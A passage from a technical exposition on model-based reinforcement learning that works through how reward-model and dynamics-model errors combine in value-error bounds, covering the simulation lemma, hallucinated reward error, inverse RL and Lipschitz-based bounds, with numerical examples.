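Lobel and Parr don't state this form, but it follows from their theorem by arithmetic. The factor 1−ε_R is the fraction of the value that remains after the reward error, and the other factor is the fraction that remains after the dynamics error. In the running example these are 0.95 and 0.5025. Their product is 0.477, so the value computed with the model is 52.3% below the true value.

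| Errors present | Model's value | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| Reward only | 95.0 | 5.0 |
| Dynamics only | 50.3 | 49.7 |
| Both | 47.7 | 52.3 |

So the retained fractions multiply, and the combined error is 2.5 smaller than the sum of the separate errors, 54.7. This difference is the interaction term. It arises because the agent in the model spends about half of its discounted time in the dead end, where the reward is already zero and underestimating it by 5% has no effect. For the same reason, reducing ε_R from 0.05 to 0.02 lowers the value error by only 1.5, rather than the 3 it would if the dynamics were right.

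The overlap argument also lowers the limit on the interaction from 9.9 to 4.97, because the visit distributions in the two environments can differ by at most 49.7% in total variation.

All this depends on the learned rewards staying between 0 and 1. If the reward model output −0.05 for the dead end, its one-step error would still be 0.05, but the model's value would fall to 45.3 and the value error would be the full 54.7, making the worst case exactly additive. Clipping the reward model's output to the known range prevents this.

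The improvement over the linear bound depends strongly on the horizon. With the same one-step errors, the worst cases as shares of the largest value are:

| γ | Dynamics error alone | Both errors | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 12.8% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 16.0% | 20.2% | 24% |
| 0.99 | 49.7% | 52.3% | 104% |
| 0.997 | 76.9% | 78.0% | 337% |

If the linear transition term is a fraction x of the largest value, its tight replacement is x/(1+x) of that value. The two are nearly equal when x is 0.05, but the tight term is half as large when x is 1. This is consistent with Lobel and Parr, who show that the original lemma is the linear approximation to their bound near zero error.

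The tighter theorem is therefore of limited help to someone who needs a strong guarantee. For the earlier target of a value error of at most 10 at γ = 0.99, it raises the limit on ε_P only from about 0.0005 to about 0.00056. At ε_P = 0.01, it lowers the bound from 104, which exceeds the largest possible error, to 52.3, but a prediction that may be off by half the range is still a poor basis for choosing a policy.

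For episodes of H steps without discounting, the same argument gives

|V − V̂| ≤ H − (1−ε_R)(1−(1−ε_P)^H)/ε_P

At H = 100 the bound is 39.8 instead of the linear version's 54.5, and at H = 200 it is 117.7 instead of 209.

Overlap also improves the additive bound from Lee and colleagues for tasks that pay only at the end. With 100 steps and a transition error of 0.01, that bound already covered the whole range of values. But the model and reality still share at least 36.6% of the probability at the last step, so with a judge that is off by at most 0.05, the value error is at most 1 − 0.95 × 0.366, or about 0.65. (This too is arithmetic, and it assumes that the judge's scores lie between 0 and 1.)

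### Two wrong models and an exact value

In the worst case both errors push the value in the same direction. Errors in opposite directions can cancel completely.

Suppose a state gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, so staying there forever has a value of 50 at γ = 0.99. The reward model predicts a reward of 0.995, and the dynamics model adds a 1% chance per step of moving to a state that gives 0 reward forever. The value computed from the two models is 0.995/0.0199 = 50, which is the true value. But ε_R is 0.495, almost half the range of rewards, and ε_P is 0.01. In the worst case, errors of this size produce a value error of 74.6.

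The errors cancel on every visit because the reward model overestimates the reward by 0.495 and the leak removes 0.99 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.495 of future value. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, call the bracketed term in the real-visit identity, R − R̂ + γ(P − P̂)V̂, the Bellman model residual. A residual of zero means only that the reward and transition errors cancel.

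With only the reward error, the model would overvalue the policy by 49.5. With only the dynamics error, it would undervalue the policy by 24.9. If the two errors simply added, the model would overvalue the policy by 24.6, but the interaction term cancels this overestimate. The leak reduces value about twice as much under the learned reward as under the true reward, because the learned reward makes the lost state look about twice as valuable.

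Improving one component can therefore make the predicted value less accurate. Replacing the reward model with a perfect one would lower the predicted value from 50 to 25.1. Replacing the dynamics model with a perfect one instead would raise it to 99.5. A team that judged these changes by how well the model predicts the current policy's return would reject both.

The step-by-step check from the real-visit form doesn't reveal the problem either, because every real step in this state gives r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s) = 0.5 + 49.5 − 50 = 0. The check can detect errors that cancel between states, such as optimism in the corridor and pessimism at the desk, because the individual terms are non-zero. Detecting errors that cancel within one state requires comparing the learned reward directly with the real reward, or the predicted next states with the real ones.

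For a single policy, such cancellations are easy to construct. If the learned reward is R̂ = V − γP̂V, the true value V solves the model's Bellman equation, however bad the dynamics model P̂ is. Keeping rewards between 0 and 1 limits which errors can be cancelled this way. In the example, cancelling a 2% leak would need a reward of 1.49, and the largest leak that a permitted reward can cancel is about 1%.

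### Why the match fails for other policies

The reward model overestimates the reward for a visit by the same amount whatever the agent does afterwards. The leak's effect on value depends on how much future value there is to lose, and therefore on the policy. We can extend the example by letting the agent leave the state, either for an end state with reward 0 or for a good state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The leak occurs whichever action the agent takes, and the model is right about everything else.

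| Policy | Overpayment per visit | Loss from the leak per visit | Real value | Model's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay forever | 0.495 | 0.495 | 50 | 50 |
| Go to the end state with probability 0.1 per step | 0.495 | 0.075 | 4.59 | 8.44 |
| Go to the end state at once | 0.495 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.995 |
| Go to the good state at once | 0.495 | 0.99 | 99.5 | 99.0 |

Every row uses the same model. It is exact for the policy that stays and estimates nearly twice the true value for the policies that go to the end state. It slightly undervalues the policy that goes to the good state, because the leak lowers the estimate more than the reward model's error raises it.

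In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) study the set of all models that give exactly the right value for some chosen policies. A model belongs to this set if, for each chosen policy, applying the model's Bellman equation once to the true value returns the true value. The leaking model meets this condition for "stay forever" but not for the other policies. Adding a policy can only shrink the set of models.

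Grimm and colleagues show that a model with the right value for every deterministic policy is good enough for planning, because its best policy is also best in the real environment. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,024 such policies. Leaving out even one can break the guarantee, since that policy may be the only optimal one and the model may have the wrong value for it. A model with exact values for all deterministic policies can still have wrong values for randomised ones. Grimm and colleagues give a three-state example in which only a randomised policy can go back and forth between two of the states, and the model gets that policy's value wrong.

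They also argue that MuZero, which plays board games and Atari games with a learned model, approximately trains for this kind of equivalence. MuZero learns to predict rewards, values and its own choice of actions, and its predicted states do not have to resemble real ones. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how far such a model stays accurate for policies other than the one that collected its data. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, two small control tasks, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

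For states that the agents visited, He and colleagues compared the predicted and real discounted rewards of every possible sequence of the next 8 actions in Cart Pole and the next 4 in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. They also used models saved at different stages of training to evaluate the agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage, and early models made large errors on later policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the comparison there covered only 5 steps.

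These results show that accuracy for one policy transfers poorly to others, but not that cancellation is the cause. He and colleagues measured total reward over a sequence and did not separate reward errors from dynamics errors. A model trained on too little data about unusual actions would show the same pattern even if its errors didn't cancel. MuZero's training also penalises every wrong reward along the recorded episodes, so it discourages the kind of compensation in the leaking example, at least on that data.

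## What happens when the reward model scores states the real world would never produce?

A dynamics error also changes what the reward model scores. From the second step of a rollout onwards, its input is a state generated by the dynamics model. This state may be hallucinated, meaning that the real environment would not have produced it at that point. Some hallucinated states could never occur in the real environment, so no recorded data can show what reward they should get.

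The simulation lemma still holds. In its real-visit form, the reward error R − R̂ counts only at states the policy visits in reality, so we can define ε_R over real states alone, as long as R̂ stays between 0 and 1 everywhere. The scores of hallucinated states enter through the dynamics term, γ(P − P̂)V̂. If the real next state is s′ but the model always generates a hallucinated state z, this term is γ(V̂(s′) − V̂(z)), and V̂(z) includes the learned reward at z. So even a reward model that is exact on every real state affects how much value error a dynamics error causes.

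### A malformed explosion

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) illustrates the problem with Shooter, a simplified video game. The player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires bullets at three targets near the top. Each shot subtracts 1 point. Hitting a target earns 10 points, or 20 for a bullseye. The target then explodes, and the shape of the explosion depends on how many points the hit earned, so a reward model can learn to predict points from explosions.

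The dynamics model predicts each pixel of the next image from a 7 × 5 window of pixels around it in the current image. When a bullet is just below a target, the windows of some pixels in the target don't include the bullet. The model can't predict that these pixels will become part of an explosion, so it generates a malformed explosion that the real game never draws.

For planning, the best score for this malformed image is probably 20, because the bullet did hit the bullseye, but that answer is specific to this model's flaw. No number of real images and their rewards can determine the right score. A hand-written reward formula can't either, since it could give the malformed image any score and still be right on every image the game can produce.

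Even when the reward formula is known, so that ε_R is zero by construction, an agent in the model can hit the bullseye and receive no reward.

### Counting wrong states or wrong rewards

Talvitie compares two ways of bounding the value error. Both use two rollouts, one in the real environment and one in the model, that start in the same state and take the same sequence of actions. At step t, the real state is s_t, the model's state is z_t and the shared action is a_t.

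The standard way (Theorem 4 in the paper) separates the reward error from the dynamics error. For rewards between 0 and 1, the value error is at most

Σ γ^t E|R(s_t, a_t) − R̂(s_t, a_t)| + 2 Σ γ^t Pr(z_t ≠ s_t)

The first sum is the reward model's error on real states. The second charges the maximum reward error whenever the model is in the wrong state, whatever score that state gets. (The factor of 2 comes from using L1 distance. Talvitie's later proof shows that a factor of 1 is enough.)

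The other way (Theorem 5) compares the two rewards directly. The value error is at most

Σ γ^t E|R(s_t, a_t) − R̂(z_t, a_t)|

Talvitie calls this sum the hallucinated reward error. It is the gap at each step between the real reward and the reward in the model's rollout.

Theorem 6 shows that the hallucinated reward error is never larger than the standard bound. If the two rollouts are in the same state at a given step, the reward gap is the ordinary reward error, which the first sum already includes. If they are in different states, the gap is at most 1, which the second sum already includes.

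In an example 20-step rollout with γ = 0.9, a bullet hits the bullseye at the fifth step. If the hit earns a reward of 1 and we ignore all other rewards and costs, the rollout's true value is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. The dynamics model generates a malformed explosion at the fifth step and correct images at all the others. The table compares three reward models that are all exact on real images.

| Score for the malformed explosion | Actual value error | Hallucinated reward error | Standard bound |
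|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.31 |

The standard bound is the same for all three because it does not depend on the score of the malformed image. A version that uses only one-step errors on real states is looser still. It gives 10.7, which exceeds 8.8, the maximum possible return over 20 steps, because it assumes that after one wrong state, every later state in the rollout is wrong too.

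The hallucinated reward error has no separate term for the dynamics. Talvitie points out that dynamics unrelated to the environment might even give the best reward predictions, and sees this as theoretical support for systems that adapt their dynamics solely to predict rewards.

Hallucinated reward error takes the absolute value at each step, so errors at different steps cannot cancel. In the previous section, the leaking model's value for "stay forever" was exactly right, at 50, because its overestimated reward offset the leak. Its hallucinated reward error is still 49.7, because the predicted reward is wrong by about 0.5 at every step.

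### When the two rollouts differ for good reasons

Talvitie's theorems assume the environment is deterministic and the rollout policy is "blind", meaning its actions may depend on earlier actions but not on the current state. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) uses two examples with a coin to show why these assumptions are needed. The examples concern errors in predicted states, but they also apply to rewards.

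In the first example, the environment flips a fair coin once and the result stays the same forever. Suppose heads earns 1 per step and tails earns 0. Even a perfect model's coin will differ from the real coin half the time. The hallucinated reward error is therefore 0.5 at every step after the flip, a discounted total of 4.5 at γ = 0.9, although the value error is zero. The bound is still valid, but it is looser than the version that uses only one-step errors, which is zero for a perfect model. Training on this measure would also damage a good reward model. The real reward is unrelated to the side the model's coin shows, so a least-squares fit would score both sides 0.5.

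In the second example, the environment is deterministic because the agent chooses which side of the coin faces up. The policy picks a side at random and then keeps the coin on that side. If it runs separately in the model and in reality, it can pick heads in one and tails in the other. Using the same sequence of actions in both avoids this, but if the policy depends on the state and the two states differ, no single action is right for both. Other researchers chose actions based only on the real state. Talvitie warns that the training data may then lack the state-action pairs that the policy would reach in the model.

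Talvitie argues that assuming a blind policy and a deterministic environment is less restrictive than it seems. Planners often use random rollouts, which are blind because their actions don't depend on the state. Many environments that look random, such as Atari games, are deterministic but too complex for the model to capture. But an agent trained inside a model normally reacts to the states it receives, so the theorems do not cover its rollouts.

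### Training on generated states

Hallucinated reward error can also serve as a training objective. Talvitie's method runs the real and generated rollouts in parallel and trains the reward model to predict each step's real reward from the generated state, whereas ordinary training uses the real state. A malformed explosion is therefore labeled with the 20 points that the real hit earned.

The 2018 experiments tested this in Shooter with a simple planner. At each step, the planner used the model to run 50 random 20-step rollouts for each action, then chose the action with the highest average return, using a discount factor of 0.9. Each training iteration used 500 parallel rollouts, followed by a 30-step test episode. Talvitie averaged the results over 50 trials.

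One of the three reward functions was a hand-written "perfect" function that checked for explosions at the three target positions. The other two were linear models that scored 3 × 3 patterns of pixels, one trained on real images and one on generated images. The linear models could represent the true reward exactly, so any failure came from the training data rather than the type of model.

Talvitie also trained the dynamics model in two ways. One used real images as inputs, and the other used generated images, with the real next image as the target. The second method trains the model to return to the real sequence of images after a mistake.

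With the 7 × 5 window, planning failed when the dynamics model had trained on real images. Training it on generated images made its rollouts more stable, but the explosions were still malformed. The results then depended on the reward function:

- With the hand-written function, planning failed. The function gave no points for a malformed explosion, so in the model shooting cost a point and hits went unrewarded.
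- With the reward model trained on real images, planning did better but still poorly.
- With the reward model trained on generated images, planning did about as well as with a perfect model of the game.

Talvitie ran two other versions of the game. In one, the bullseyes moved from side to side, and the dynamics model could not predict their direction from a single image. Both learned reward models beat the hand-written function, and the one trained on generated images did best. In the other, a 7 × 7 window let the dynamics model predict every pixel correctly. With dynamics trained on generated images, the reward model trained on real images still beat the hand-written function, because it gave sensible scores to slightly wrong images. Talvitie calls those scores a coincidence, since nothing in the reward model's training data guided them.

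These experiments show that an exact reward function can make planning fail when the dynamics are wrong, but not how often this happens. They used one small game, in which the score is 0 or 20 points depending on a few pixels. If the reward changes little between similar states, a slightly wrong state gets nearly the right score without special training, as the next section explains.

Talvitie also proves a regret guarantee for the method. Even if the dynamics model is inaccurate, the trained policies do well on average when some available reward model has a low hallucinated reward error for the learned dynamics, the exploration data cover the states that a good policy visits, and the planner is adequate. However, the method trains the dynamics model without accounting for the reward, so it may miss a better combination of dynamics and reward models.

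The main practical drawback is that the real environment has to run alongside the model and supply a reward at every step. This is easy for a game, but if the reward is a human judgement, someone has to grade each step of the real rollouts, and a new dynamics model with different flaws will need new pairs.

Learned values have a similar problem. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and Imani, 2020) studies agents that update their value estimates with simulated experience. Its "Hallucinated Value Hypothesis" is that moving a real state's value towards the value of a simulated state can mislead the policy. Three of the four algorithms it compares do this. The fourth runs the model backwards from a real state to generate states that could have led to it, and updates the values of those generated states instead. The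 results supported the hypothesis. The problem could also affect agents like that of Hafner and colleagues, which use a network to estimate the reward after the last state of a rollout, because that state may be hallucinated too.

### Rewards inferred from behaviour

So far, the dynamics model has affected the reward model only through the states it generates. A dynamics error can also get into the learned reward function in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is good, or nearly so, under that reward.

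*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives the example of a person who prefers a treasure to a carrot but recommends the path to the carrot, because the treasure is very hard to reach. Suppose the treasure is worth 1 and the path to it succeeds 10% of the time, while the carrot is worth 0.3 and its path always succeeds. The carrot path has the higher expected value, 0.3 against 0.1. But if the learner's dynamics model gives the treasure path a 90% chance of success, the recommendation makes sense only if the carrot is worth at least 90% as much as the treasure.

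The Bellman equation shows how the error enters in general. For an action that the expert takes, the true reward is R = V − γPV, where V is the value of the expert's policy. A learner that assigns the same values but uses the wrong dynamics infers R̂ = V − γP̂V. The reward error is therefore

R̂ − R = γ(P − P̂)V

Lindner and colleagues prove a corresponding bound for episodes of fixed length, with the term Σ V(s′)·|P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)|, summed over the next states s′, plus a term for errors in estimating what the expert does. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the discounted version to several agents. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The theorem guarantees only that one of the inferred candidates is this close to the true reward, and an algorithm may pick another.

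As the previous section showed, a learned reward of this form cancels the dynamics error exactly, so the expert's policy has its true value in the model. In the leaking model, for example, the 1% leak makes the inferred reward for staying 0.995 instead of 0.5.

A transition error of 0.01 therefore produces a reward error of 0.495. In the worst case, the reward error is γε_P/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε_P = 0.01, this is 0.99, which is almost the whole range of rewards. The errors cancel only for the expert's policy, and only while the two models are used together.

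ε_R and ε_P are therefore not independent when the learner infers the reward this way. The simulation lemma is still valid, but its reward term now contains part of the dynamics error.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call a method robust if every reward function it could infer from the observed behaviour is close to the true one. Their preferred distance measure is zero only when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that very mild mistakes in the assumptions about behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that none of the three standard models of expert behaviour is robust to even a slight error in the transition function.

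Other results are more reassuring. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a similar lack of robustness, but notes that its definition of robustness requires *exactly* the same best policies or ranking of policies, and that nearly correct dynamics presumably give similar ones. In the setting of *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024), the performance loss goes to zero as the transition error does.

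The disagreement depends partly on which reward functions are possible. Suppose a reward is +x if a coin lands heads and −x if it lands tails, and the learner's model gives each side a probability of 0.5. The model's average reward is zero for every x, so it predicts the same behaviour for every x and the learner cannot rule out any value from the data. If the real probability of heads is 0.51, the true average is 0.02x, which can be arbitrarily large if x has no limit. If rewards must lie within a range of width 1, the average is at most 0.01. Known limits on the reward cap the error, but it can still be large within them. In the leaking model, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward error is 0.495.

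*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's. The bound grows linearly with the effective horizon for errors about the expert's policy and quadratically for dynamics errors, as in the simulation lemma. The paper concludes that methods that estimate rewards and dynamics together need to explicitly encourage accurate dynamics.

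### Preferences about situations with hidden states

People can also compare recordings of real behaviour and say which they prefer, so nobody has to judge a generated state. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) shows that the dynamics model still matters when part of the real state is hidden. For example, a chatbot receives a user's messages but has no direct access to the user's goals, on which the reward may depend.

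The learner then has to estimate the hidden state before it can fit a reward function:

1. A learned model of the dynamics and observations turns each recording into a series of beliefs, which are probability distributions over the hidden states.
2. The learner uses these beliefs to compute the average reward features at each step and adds them up over the recording.
3. It fits the reward parameters so that differences in total reward predict people's choices.

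A dynamics error distorts the beliefs, which distort the features and then the reward. Let N be the number of comparisons, ε_b the average total variation distance between the learner's beliefs and the correct ones, and ζ a constant that stabilises the fit. Ignoring logarithms, Zolnouri and Cayci bound the error in the reward parameters by

C₁/√N + C₂ε_b/√ζ + C₃√ζ

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ depend on the problem. They choose ζ roughly proportional to ε_b, so the last two terms shrink with √ε_b. Reducing the belief error from 0.04 to 0.01 roughly halves them. Collecting more comparisons reduces only the first term.

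The bound on the error in the beliefs requires the influence of past states to fade quickly. Each step adds a new error and multiplies the old one by a factor α, which must be below 1. The accumulated error is then at most 1/(1−α) times the error from one step, or twice that error at α = 0.5. The condition on α fails in a deterministic environment if an action leads from two different states to two different next states. Talvitie's theorems require deterministic environments, so the bound does not apply to most of the environments they cover.

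Zolnouri and Cayci tested the last stage with 20 hidden states, 10-step recordings and between 10 and 50,000 comparisons. They set the belief error directly, at values from 0.05 to 0.30, instead of learning a dynamics model. The median reward error over 100 trials fell with more comparisons and was generally higher when the belief error was larger.

The theoretical bound is much too loose to predict these errors. For the smallest belief error tested, the bound never falls below about 8, no matter how many comparisons there are. The limits on the parameters alone keep these errors below about 4.4 in the same units.

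A corollary converts the parameter error into a value error by multiplying it by B/((1−γ)√ζ), where B is the maximum size of the reward features. The last term of the parameter bound is 2r√ζ, where r is the maximum size of the parameters, so it alone adds 2Br/(1−γ) to the value bound. Any two permitted reward functions differ in value by at most this much, so the bound holds trivially. A useful bound would need comparisons that vary every reward feature enough to determine its weight. With enough such comparisons, the same argument would give a value error that shrinks with √ε_b.

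## How do the bounds change when dynamics and rewards are smooth?

In Talvitie's game, a few wrong pixels could make the agent miss a bullseye. Many dynamics errors are milder. If a robot is one millimetre from its predicted position, the reward and everything that follows are almost the same.

Bounds based on total variation distance are no tighter for such a near miss than for a large one. Here ε_P is 1, so at γ = 0.99 even the tight bound allows a value error of 99 out of 100 with a perfect reward model. A more useful bound has to depend on the distance between the two positions, and it needs an assumption about how quickly rewards and dynamics change with position.

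### Measuring how far a prediction misses

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. If each distribution puts all its probability on a single state, the Wasserstein distance is the distance between those two states, here one millimetre.

Suppose each successful step takes the parcel robot one metre forward. The model that predicts success with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9 has misplaced 0.1 of the probability by one metre, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 metres. If it had misplaced that probability by 50 metres, the Wasserstein distance would be 5 metres. The total variation distance is 0.1 in both cases.

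*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) gives an example with random dynamics. The environment adds or subtracts a number c₁ at random, and the model adds or subtracts c₂. If the possible outcomes don't overlap, the total variation distance is again 1, but the Wasserstein distance is |c₁ − c₂|.

Wasserstein distance also solves the problem with the coin from the previous section, where even a perfect model looked wrong half the time. It pairs the outcomes to minimize the average distance between them, matching heads with heads and tails with tails, so a perfect model has distance zero.

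Lipschitz constants let us turn distances into bounds on differences in value. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit change in its input. If the reward falls steadily from 1 at the desk to 0 one metre away, its Lipschitz constant L_r is 1 per metre, so a position error of one millimetre changes the reward by at most 0.001. Similarly, if two distributions are a Wasserstein distance W apart, the averages of a function with Lipschitz constant K under the two distributions differ by at most K·W.

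### How far a rollout drifts

Write ε_dyn for the dynamics model's largest one-step error in Wasserstein distance, and L for the Lipschitz constant of the real dynamics. Asadi and colleagues bound the distance between the real and predicted states after n steps of the same actions by

ε_dyn · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1))

The proof bounds the distance between the two states one step at a time. If they are a distance d apart, the real dynamics would take them to states at most L·d apart. The model's error then adds at most ε_dyn. The argument also works with the learned dynamics in place of the real ones, so L can be the smaller of the two Lipschitz constants.

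With a one-step error of 1 mm, the drift never exceeds 10 mm if L = 0.9, because old errors shrink at each step. After 100 steps, it can reach 100 mm if L = 1 and 138 metres if L = 1.1.

For random dynamics, Asadi and colleagues describe each action as a random choice among deterministic functions and take the largest Lipschitz constant of those functions. This constant can be large even in simple environments. In their grid world it is 2, because if two robots stand side by side and both try to move up, but a wall blocks one of them, the distance between them grows from 1 to 2.

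Asadi and colleagues then turn drift into a bound on value error, for a fixed policy and a known reward that depends only on the state. They show that the bound is exact for some linear systems. Suppose the real dynamics multiply the state by L, the model also adds ε_dyn, and the reward is proportional to the state. If both start at zero, the real state stays there, and the predicted state's drift equals the theorem's bound.

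### Adding a learned reward

Timor and colleagues extend this result to a learned reward model. They assume deterministic dynamics and a policy whose action changes by at most L_π per unit change in state. L_f and L_r are the Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics and the true reward, with respect to state and action jointly.

Let d_t be the distance between the real and predicted states at step t. Both rollouts start in the same state, so d₀ = 0. At each later step the policy sees two different states, so its two actions can differ by L_π·d_t. The real dynamics turn the combined difference in state and action into a distance of at most L_f(1+L_π)·d_t, and the dynamics model adds its own error:

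d_{t+1} ≤ L_f(1+L_π)·d_t + ε_dyn

With C = L_f(1+L_π), it follows by induction that

d_t ≤ ε_dyn · (1 + C + C² + … + C^(t−1))

The rewards at step t differ for two reasons. The true reward is different at the two states, by at most L_r(1+L_π)·d_t. The reward model also makes its own error of at most ε_R at the predicted state. Discounting and adding up these differences over all steps gives the lemma:

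|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γL_r(1+L_π)·ε_dyn / [(1−γ)(1−γL_f(1+L_π))]

The reward term is the same as in the simulation lemma. The dynamics term has a factor of 1/(1−γ) because the model makes a new error at every step. Its other factor, 1/(1−γC), replaces the second effective horizon and sums the effects of each error on later steps. The lemma requires γC < 1 because otherwise that sum is infinite.

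An earlier paper, *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), has nearly the same dynamics term but assumes an exact reward.

For a policy that takes the same action in every state (L_π = 0), the dynamics coefficient is γL_r/[(1−γ)(1−γL_f)]. The table shows this coefficient at γ = 0.99 and the resulting bound on the value error when the dynamics model is off by 1 mm and L_r is 1 per metre.

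| L_f | Dynamics coefficient | Value error for 1 mm | Value error with reward gaps capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 908·L_r | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 9,900·L_r | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 1.01 | 990,000·L_r | 990 | 23.6 |
| 1.02 | none | none | 35.1 |

For L_f up to 1, the bound is far tighter than the 99 that total variation distance gives for the same model. But raising L_f slightly, to 1.02, makes γL_f equal to 1.0098, so the condition fails and the lemma gives no bound.

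The bound is this sensitive partly because it ignores the range of the rewards. Rewards between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, however far the states have drifted. The last column applies this limit at every step, which is arithmetic and not part of the lemma. Timor and colleagues leave open what happens when γC ≥ 1. With bounded rewards, the value error at L_f = 1.02 is at most about 35 in this example. This is a weak guarantee, but it rules out most of the range of possible value errors.

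*DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) points out that short episodes also avoid the condition. If the dynamics double the gap between any two states at each step, with the same 1 mm error and no discounting, the value error over 10 steps is at most about 1 out of 10. One step later, the two states can be more than a metre apart, and their rewards can differ by the full range.

### Feedback that corrects errors

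The lemma assumes that every reaction of the policy can widen the gap. With γ = 0.99 and L_f = 0.9, raising L_π from 0 to 0.1 increases the dynamics coefficient from 908 to about 5,470. The condition fails when L_π exceeds 0.122.

Many policies react to the state in order to correct deviations. Suppose the next state is s + a and the policy picks a = −0.5s. Any gap between two rollouts then halves at every step. But L_f is 1 and L_π is 0.5, so C is 1.5 and the lemma does not apply at γ = 0.99.

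Using a single Lipschitz constant for the policy and the dynamics together solves this problem. Under this policy, the next state is 0.5s, so the combined constant is 0.5. The bound from Asadi and colleagues uses this constant and gives a coefficient of 196·L_r if the reward depends only on the state. *A Contraction Approach* also uses a single constant for the policy and the model together.

When a policy chooses between separate actions, such as "left" and "right", it is a step function at the point where the choice switches, so L_π has no finite value. The value of the best policy can still be smooth, because both actions are equally good at that point. Gelada and colleagues prove that the value of the model's optimal policy has a Lipschitz constant of at most K_R/(1−γK_P), where K_R and K_P are the Lipschitz constants of the learned reward and dynamics. This bound does not depend on L_π,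 but it covers only the policy that is optimal in the model, not every policy tried before reaching it.

### Using the steepness of the value function

Gelada and colleagues use a latent model, which compresses each observation into a short list of numbers and then predicts in that compressed space. An Atari frame has 33,600 pixel values, but the positions and velocities of the ball and the two paddles are enough to play Pong. Distances between such latent states can be more meaningful than distances between images.

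Their bound combines both errors:

|V − V̂| ≤ (ε_R + γK_V·ε_dyn)/(1−γ)

Here K_V is the Lipschitz constant of the policy's value in the model, and ε_dyn is the distance between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the real one. (The paper states the bound for action values, which fix the first action.) The bound follows from the real-visit identity, in which the dynamics error per visit is γ(P − P̂)V̂, because a distance of ε_dyn can change the average of V̂ by at most K_V·ε_dyn.

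For the parcel robot, the model's values at the desk and one metre before it differ by 1.16, so K_V is 1.16 per metre. The bound is (0.05 + 0.9 × 1.16 × 0.1)/0.1 = 1.54, the same as with the span. In a 100-metre corridor, the span could be much larger, but the robot would still lose only one metre of progress when a wheel slipped. K_V accounts for this because it measures the change in value per metre.

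The lemma from Timor and colleagues has the same structure and corresponds to the model-visit identity, which uses the true value V instead of V̂. The Lipschitz constant of V is at most L_r(1+L_π)/(1−γC), and using this bound as K_V gives exactly their dynamics term. In Acharjee and Ravindran (2026), *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics*, the value is a weighted sum of latent features, and the largest weight replaces K_V.

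The two forms need different constants. Timor and colleagues conclude from their lemma that smoother *learned* models tighten the bound, but their proof uses the constants of the real dynamics and the true reward, which training can't change. Their conclusion does follow if the same induction is run with the roles swapped, propagating the gap through the learned dynamics and evaluating both states with the learned reward.

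Swapping the roles also changes where the reward model has to be accurate. The error bound ε_R now has to hold only at real states, rather than at the states the dynamics model generates as in the original proof. The smoothness of the learned reward limits how much the predicted reward can change between a real state and a nearby generated one. A smooth reward model therefore gives a slightly wrong state nearly the right reward, even without the special training that Talvitie used.

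The drawback is that a jagged reward model amplifies every dynamics error. Suppose a reward model is within 0.05 of the true reward at every real state, but its output changes by 0.1 within a millimetre. Its Lipschitz constant is then at least 100 per metre, versus 1 for the true reward. In the swapped bound with L_f = 0.9, the dynamics term rises from 0.91 to at least 91.

Gelada and colleagues also bound the average value error over the states that the policy visits in the real environment. The bound is the same expression, with ε_R and ε_dyn replaced by their averages over those visits. The values may still be wrong in states that the policy rarely reaches.

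### Testing the lemma

Timor and colleagues checked their lemma on 525 configurations. Each had known dynamics and rewards, a perturbed copy of both, and a fixed policy, so they could calculate the true value error and every constant in the bound. In 150 synthetic configurations, the dynamics and rewards were Lipschitz everywhere. The other 375 were linear-quadratic control problems, in which the next state is a linear function of the state and action and the reward is quadratic. A quadratic reward gets steeper without limit, so they used its Lipschitz constant on the bounded region that contained the rollouts.

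| | Configurations | Median overshoot of the bound | Largest share of the bound reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 150 | 286 times | 99.95% |
| Linear-quadratic | 375 | 29 times | 99.9% |

The value error never exceeded the bound. A correct theorem guarantees this when its assumptions hold, so the result only checks the algebra and the code. The bound's looseness is more informative. In a typical linear-quadratic problem, the bound is about 29 times the actual value error.

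Dividing the bound by its median overshoot would not reliably estimate the value error. In about two-thirds of the synthetic configurations, the value error was less than 1% of the bound. In the rest, it was more than half of the bound, and in some it was almost equal to it. The dynamics and reward errors and the constants aren't enough to tell which group a new problem belongs to.

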